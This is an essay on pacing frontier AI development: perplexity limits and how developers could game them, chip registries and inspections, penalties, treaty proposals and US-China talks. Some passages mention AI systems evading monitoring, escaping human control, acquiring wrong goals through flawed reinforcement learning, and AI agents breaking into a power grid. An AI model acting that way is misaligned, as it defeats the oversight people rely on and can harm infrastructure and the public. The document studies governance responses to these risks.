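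The proposal leaves out most of what an enforceable agreement would need. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that it doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Pachocki also set no first limit. OpenAI's figures come from a test on its own internal code, which competitors can't use, and Microsoft's AI chief objects that different companies' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. An independent body could probably solve that problem by testing every company's models on the same secret text.

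Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. But he argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit, mainly that it does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which rewards teach a model to solve problems and write code. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports his comparison of four OpenAI models, scored on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index.

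| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

Kaplan also thinks a perplexity limit would be easy to game. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a developer could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost. A company that couldn't improve pretraining would also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce AI with the wrong goals. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement-learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

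Pachocki had already admitted that perplexity misses gains from reasoning, and he proposed using it alongside other measurements. Kaplan would add tests of the finished model's abilities, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. He would also have companies wait before using a new model to build its successor. The two scientists disagree more about how much weight perplexity should carry in setting limits than about whether to have limits.

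Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support a perplexity limit but think other ways of slowing down would be better. They point out that a company could game the limit with a model that never produces the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to any text containing that letter, so its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick, but to catch subtler ones they would have to read the training code and data and try to bring out abilities the company had hidden. Larsen and colleagues also worry that existing pretrained models may be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through later training alone, and that those researchers could probably build smarter AI without breaking the limit.

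### Finding hidden chips and forbidden training runs

To enforce a limit on compute, governments could keep a registry of every advanced chip, from the factory to its current owner and location. Inspectors would check a random sample. If a share f of the registered chips is doing forbidden work and inspectors examine k of them, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^k

If a state misuses 5 percent of its chips, inspectors who sample 60 have a 95 percent chance of finding a misused one, however many chips the state owns. If it misuses only 0.1 percent, they need to sample about 3,000 for the same chance.

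Inspectors would also need to know what a chip had been doing. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a copy of part of the model they are training. The developer would hand over a record of the whole training run, and inspectors would repeat parts of the run and compare the results with the saved copies. Another mechanism would check a chip's location by timing its reply to a signal. If the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 300 kilometres away, because nothing travels faster than light. But owners have physical access to their chips and can tamper with them, and most chips already in use were not designed for such checks.

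A registry also cannot track chips that never enter it. An estimated 660,000 H100 equivalents have been smuggled into China. If they were all in one place and efficiently linked, they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in under five days. This is unlikely because they are scattered among many owners, but it shows how much computing power a registry started today could miss. Inspectors would have to look for unregistered chips through electricity use, satellite images, purchase records and informants.

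Inspectors have to detect a forbidden training run before it finishes. A hidden site with 30,000 H100s needs about three months for a run of 10²⁶ operations. If algorithms keep improving at the rate Epoch AI estimated, 16 months from now the same site could train an equally capable model in about three and a half weeks. Inspectors would then have to visit almost four times as often to get the same warning.

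Voluntary pauses are even harder to check. On 30 November Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that no outsider saw the original date or will see the new run begin. A delay that competitors can't verify may still make the model safer, but it gives them no reason to slow down.

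Amodei wants American law to require outside evaluators inside AI companies, with the same access as employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). This might work well within one country, but if rival countries inspected each other's companies, a Chinese inspector with an employee's access to Anthropic could learn how to build its models. The Reagan administration had a similar problem in 1987, when it retreated from its demand for very intrusive inspections once Gorbachev seemed willing to accept them, because Soviet inspectors would have had the same rights in American factories.

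### Penalties and rewards

Detection deters violations only if the penalty outweighs the gain. American AI companies currently face little penalty for breaking their joint promises. In September 2026, six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding" rather than legally enforceable, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*.

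The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran offers a model for penalties that a great power can't veto. If a party complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore use its veto only to block continued relief. Britain, France and Germany used this mechanism in 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise the result. Their refusal shows that even automatic penalties depend on powerful states to carry them out.

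In an AI agreement, the automatic penalty could be a halt to chip deliveries, which would soon leave a country behind. Chips could also require a licence that expires unless an international body renews it, so a cheating state's existing stock would stop working. China would need to trust that Washington didn't secretly control the licences, and it is far from doing so. In July 2025 its regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in the H20 chip. Both penalties would also weaken as China learned to make its own chips, and it is unclear who could impose them on the United States.

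Sharing the rewards could make cheating less tempting. In the RAND game, with payoffs of 10 for the first country to build AGI and 2 for the other, a country gains by accelerating against a slow rival unless the shared cost is above 1.6. If both agree that the winner will transfer 3 to the loser, they end up with 7 and 5, and a shared cost above 0.4 is enough to remove that gain. When the cost is 1, the transfer turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt without changing either country's expected payoff from mutual restraint.

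The difficulty is that the winner has to compensate the loser after it has become much stronger. It could provide access to current models or a guaranteed supply of compute earlier, but this might help a rival cheat. Canada gave India a research reactor in the 1950s for peaceful use, and India used it to make the plutonium for its first nuclear explosion.

### How the larger designs would deal with a cheat

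Some researchers want to replace the race with a single international project. A 2023 proposal for a Multinational AGI Consortium would give one institution the sole right to build the most advanced AI. Members would share the results, so losing access would be a serious punishment. But a member that left would take with it scientists who knew the project's methods. The project therefore needs inspections and a ban on rival projects, as Baruch's authority did.

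A treaty against superintelligence avoids giving members those methods. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, including David Abecassis, drafted one in 2025. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the American reporting threshold, and require monitoring of any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach the cap. The treaty would also ban research that makes dangerous AI easier to build, because better algorithms would otherwise make the cap ineffective. That ban is the hardest part to enforce, since researchers can come up with ideas without using any chips. As a last resort, members could disable a violator's facilities, which would raise the same problems as MAIM.

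The philosopher William MacAskill's proposal for a global convention (2026) settles much less in advance. When AI began to accelerate its own development dramatically, countries would pause briefly to negotiate treaties on how to govern what followed. A short pause limits what a cheat can gain. At METR's estimated rate of progress, a developer that kept working through a one-month pause would have AI able to complete tasks about 21 percent longer, though the gain would be larger if progress had already accelerated. Any lasting protection against cheats would have to come from the treaties, which diplomats would negotiate under great pressure.

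*AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), a scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes a much longer slowdown. More time gives safety researchers a better chance, but it can also increase the reward for cheating. Larsen and colleagues, who work at the project, warn that if companies keep inventing better algorithms without using them, a company that breaks the limit or steals the ideas could very quickly reach the level AI would have reached without the slowdown. If algorithms improved for two years at the rate Epoch AI estimates, a cheater could immediately get eight times as much out of its chips. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on pretraining algorithms. They still think a temporary limit can be worthwhile, because the extra time may help more than the later burst of progress hurts.

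Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy relies on resilience. It needs no agreement that a rival could break, which is a great advantage if negotiations fail. But resilient data centres and better defences can't stop a company in either country from cutting corners on safety, and they offer limited protection if a highly capable AI escapes human control. Rideout is therefore better as insurance alongside an agreement than as a replacement for one, provided each side can still inspect the facilities the other protects.

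### Official talks between Washington and Beijing

The official talks are much more modest than these designs. In September 2026, the two governments agreed to establish a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits alongside the AI safety channel, which is for reporting incidents, according to their statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the governments to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in charge. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he did not say whether the incident channel was working.

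Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should not act autonomously in major military actions (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026), while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The leaders announced no major breakthrough, and China had threatened countermeasures that same week against the new American rule on remote access to chips (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*).

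In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of Brookings says an arms-control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. A US-China channel for discussing AI incidents could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid by accident, Washington would need to tell Beijing quickly that it had not ordered an attack. But Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in the same article, asks what counts as an incident and who will answer at each end.

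The Cold War suggests that rivals can open a communication channel long before they agree to limit their weapons. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and first agreed to limit their nuclear missiles in 1972. If AGI is two or three years away, the United States and China don't have nine years to get from a hotline to an agreement on limits.

### Whether restraint rewards cheats and authoritarian states

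The most common objection to restraint is that honest countries would slow down while dishonest ones overtook them. Amodei applies a version of it to the American lead, arguing that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects that have not slowed down will pull ahead. He therefore wants to keep the lead as large as possible. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large the lead would have to be before America could safely slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian argues that the required lead depends more on fear of China than on China's measured progress, so no lead may ever seem large enough.

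ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* questions whether China would keep its current pace if American companies slowed down. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't learn from American models, copy proven methods or steal secrets. If American companies held back new models for another six months, the material available for Chinese companies to learn from would be roughly six months older. Limits on American compute would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate its companies without first reaching an agreement with China.

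This reply is strongest for a moderate slowdown. Overtaking is harder than catching up, because a follower that draws level has nobody left to copy. But China's own research and chip production would continue, and during a long pause they might be enough for it to overtake, so a long pause would need Chinese participation and verification. The objection is a good reason not to rely on promises, as the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme showed. It is a weaker argument against agreements with inspections, because without an agreement a rival can build whatever it likes without hiding it.

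Restraint might also lead to authoritarian control at home. *Governance of superintelligence* (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, 2023) argued that stopping superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might not work. Altman and Brockman now say they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control. The amount of surveillance needed to enforce a limit depends on how much hardware it takes to break it. While a dangerous training run needs tens of thousands of chips, inspectors can concentrate on large data centres and leave ordinary computers alone. If better algorithms reduce the number to a few hundred, inspectors would have to search universities, offices and perhaps private homes.
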